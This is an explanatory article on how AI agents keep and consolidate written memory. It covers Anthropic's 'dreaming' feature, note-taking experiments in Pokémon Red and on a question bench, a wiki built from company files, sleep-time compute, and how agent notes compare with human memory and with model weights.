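Each session starts with a fresh context window. The software saves a transcript of the user's requests, the agent's actions and the results. The agent can also write notes in a folder, called a memory store, and read them in later sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a guide for developers, agents add to these stores a little at a time, so duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries build up over many sessions.

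Anthropic began offering dreaming to selected developers in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process. A dream has four steps:

1. Claude receives a memory store and the transcripts of Anthropic's permitted number of past sessions, from 1 to 100.
2. It looks for errors in the notes and for patterns across sessions, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.
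3. It writes a reorganised store, in which it merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries with the latest values.
4. The developer reviews the result, or lets it take effect automatically.

By default, a dream leaves the old store intact, so a developer can discard the result if it is bad. Anthropic also lets developers set a dream to overwrite the old store.

Chatbots already used a simpler process called compaction, which shortens a long conversation to its most relevant points. Compaction works within one conversation, while dreaming can combine the sessions of many agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *The Architecture of Forgetting* describes a similar feature, also called dreaming, in the open-source agent program OpenClaw. It automatically moves information from daily notes into a long-term memory file, in three phases loosely modelled on sleep.

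Anthropic reports that in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

### Choosing what to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* treats each note as a prediction, because an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. One of its experiments, which 机器之心 describes, used a test called Continual Learning Bench. Claude answered a series of questions by searching a database. After each attempt, it received the correct answer and could write a note. Every question began a new session, so only the notes carried over.

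The most useful notes came from a cycle in which the model recorded a failure, guessed the cause, tested the guess and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after guessing and left scattered files of untested ideas. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the cycle.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838 with notes, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833. This is good evidence that notes help, because it compares each model with itself. It isn't evidence that dreaming helps, because the agents wrote these notes as they worked.

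Detailed instructions about what to record could make notes less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes. Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its notes, but its score nearly doubled with instructions to read them first and test its guesses.

Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It had made a file for each battle, item and character, and many of these files soon went out of date. At one point it used 17 steps to create six files and delete nine without making a move in the game.

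Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of notes, plus a summary file at the top, and had four badges. It left out anything already on the screen, such as its location and money, and kept plans and rules it had tested. For example, after failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it found that changing the timing of its button presses worked, and wrote this down for next time.

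The comparison changes the model as well as the notes, so it can't show that fewer notes are better. Fable 5 is a far more capable model and might have earned more badges with no notes at all. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) recommends the better test of comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks.

### The wrong side of Mount Moon

The clearest example of what dreaming can add also comes from *Pokémon Red*. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with a western entrance and an eastern exit. A one-way drop near the entrance puts the player back on the earlier road.

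Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that the building was east of Mount Moon when it was on the west side. On leaving the building, it therefore recorded Mount Moon as finished, walked on and went over the drop. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude wrongly concluded that it had walked too far west. It went over the drop three times, retreated to an earlier town, and had still not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

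The researchers then ran a dream on the folder that contained the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, Claude went straight back to the mountain and reached Cerulean City.

A single pair of runs can't show how often dreaming corrects such errors, but it does show how a correction can work. The agent had seen enough to place the building correctly, and the transcripts preserved that information even though the note was wrong. Dreaming would not help with an error that couldn't be detected from the transcripts.

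### Building a wiki from company files

A dream can also produce a wiki, a set of linked pages, each covering what the agent knows about one subject. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents worked through the files over up to 128 sessions, writing pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the originals. Claude then answered 25 questions, and the researchers graded its answers against a list of criteria.

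| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---:|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Wiki and search | 61% |

The wiki was a worse source than ordinary search, but it improved the results when Claude had both. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, though building it used tokens too. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, for instance, people would have to ask 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as building the wiki used.

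The eight-point gain over search is uncertain because the test had only 25 questions. The files also did not record the agent's own past work, so the experiment is closer to a person studying an archive than to someone consolidating the day's experiences.

The benefit of a wiki depended on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of these questions required information from several files. In another task, where searching one document was usually enough to find the answer, a wiki made no clear difference. A third wiki was 1.77 times as large as the ten documents it was meant to organise.

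Notes can interfere with one another too. In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote contract terms into a shared wiki table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list. Claude reviewed the failure and rewrote the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms exactly, and coverage improved. Separate pages prevented interference much as separate embeddings do in ByteDance's recommender.

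### Working on a problem before the question arrives

Anthropic's version of dreaming draws on sleep-time compute. Lin, Snell and colleagues developed this method at the University of California, Berkeley, and Letta, an agent software company, and described it in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). A model normally starts to reason when a user asks a question, but it often has the relevant documents or code well before then. It could use the idle time to work out things the user is likely to need.

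To test this, the researchers split mathematics problems into background and a question. One background describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns to remove either one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From these rules alone, a model can work out that Bob can always win if dividing the number of counters by five leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. When the model is then asked how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob win, it only has to count them, which gives 809.

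In the experiments, a model first received only the background and wrote down inferences that might be useful. It later received the question along with its rewritten version of the background. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini attempted thousands of school-level problems, and four models designed for longer reasoning attempted 60 problems from the AIME competition.

When the models had little time to answer, preparation let them reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generally did better with five separate sets of prepared notes than with ten.

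These figures leave out the tokens used for preparation. Lin and colleagues also estimated the total cost, counting a token produced while a user waits as ten times as expensive as one produced in advance:

average cost per question = 10 × tokens per answer + preparation tokens ÷ number of questions

Suppose a preparation token costs 1 unit, an answer token costs 10, and 6,000 tokens of preparation shorten each answer from 500 tokens to 100. Without preparation, each answer costs 5,000 units. With preparation, a single answer costs 7,000 units in total, so preparing costs more than it saves. If users ask ten questions about the same background, the average falls to 1,600 units per question. In the researchers' test, which also used ten questions per background, the average cost fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

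Preparation also helps little when the question is hard to predict. The researchers used another language model to measure how likely each question was, given its background, and the benefit of preparation grew with that likelihood. When models had plenty of time to answer, ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the school problems, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distracting material. The o1 model gained little from preparation on AIME.

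The pattern was similar in a more realistic test, in which an agent had to identify the files that a change to a large program would affect. Preparation reduced token use by up to about a third when the budget for answering was small, but ordinary reasoning worked better when the budget was large.

### How notes compare with human memory

An agent that dreams records events as they happen, reviews them when it has no new work and keeps only some of them, which is roughly the order in which the hippocampus and neocortex are thought to handle an experience. 机器之心 adds that chemical signals released around the time of an experience can mark it for more frequent replay, and that an agent can similarly flag an important event in its log. In people, though, Berres found little sign that sleep favours memories marked as important. 박 points out that the brain comparison helps explain Anthropic's design,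 but that no experiment shows agents remembering the way people do.

The main difference is that an agent's notes never become part of the model, whereas consolidation changes the neocortex itself. An agent is more like someone with amnesia who keeps an excellent diary and has to find and reread the right page every time. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, makes a related point about chatbots, which seem to keep adapting because of their stored summaries, although the model is unchanged.

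Relying on written notes limits what an agent can learn from experience. Fable 5's note about Magikarp is useful because the model can already read, plan and play the game. The note doesn't make the model any better at timing its button presses in general. A note also can't carry over a skill that is hard to put into words, such as a feel for which moves are promising. The rats in the motor experiment, by contrast, performed a practised movement faster after sleep.

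An agent has an advantage over a sleeping brain because it can check its notes against an exact transcript. A person who misremembers an event has no such record in their head, and replaying the mistake may strengthen it.

### Notes or weights

For a developer, the best thing about notes is that people can read them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of every change, including the agent and session each note came from. A developer can restore an earlier version, remove private details or export the files. Developers can't remove a customer's address from a neural network by deleting one weight, because a fact's effects are spread over many weights that also do other things. Deleting a note may not fully remove the address either, if it remains in a transcript or on another page of the wiki.

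Notes also avoid catastrophic forgetting. Adding a file about penguins doesn't change a file about robins, and the model's general abilities stay intact. An agent can record a fact after a single mention, without repeated training. Each user can have separate notes while everyone shares the same model, which makes it much easier for the agent to remember one person's project.

The drawback is that a note has no effect until it is loaded into the context window. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test called Continual-ARC, but chose only six entries to load before receiving the next puzzle. The right rule was loaded on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, or 26%. Knowledge in the weights can also be hard to retrieve, as the trouble with reworded questions shows, but retrieving it doesn't depend on a program choosing the right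 note.

Loading every note would solve that problem, but each note takes up tokens, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows long instruction files less reliably, according to its documentation. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. Dreaming is partly meant to keep this index short. A false entry in the index does more harm than one in a rarely opened file, because the agent reads the index in every session.

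Out-of-date notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study that tested agents after the facts had changed. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while agents scored 0.21 whether they only added notes or replaced old entries with the newest ones. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

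Notes could eventually be used to update the weights as well. Lin and colleagues suggest training models on the text they write during idle time. Dreaming would then select and check the material before a later training run, although the training would bring back the risk of forgetting.
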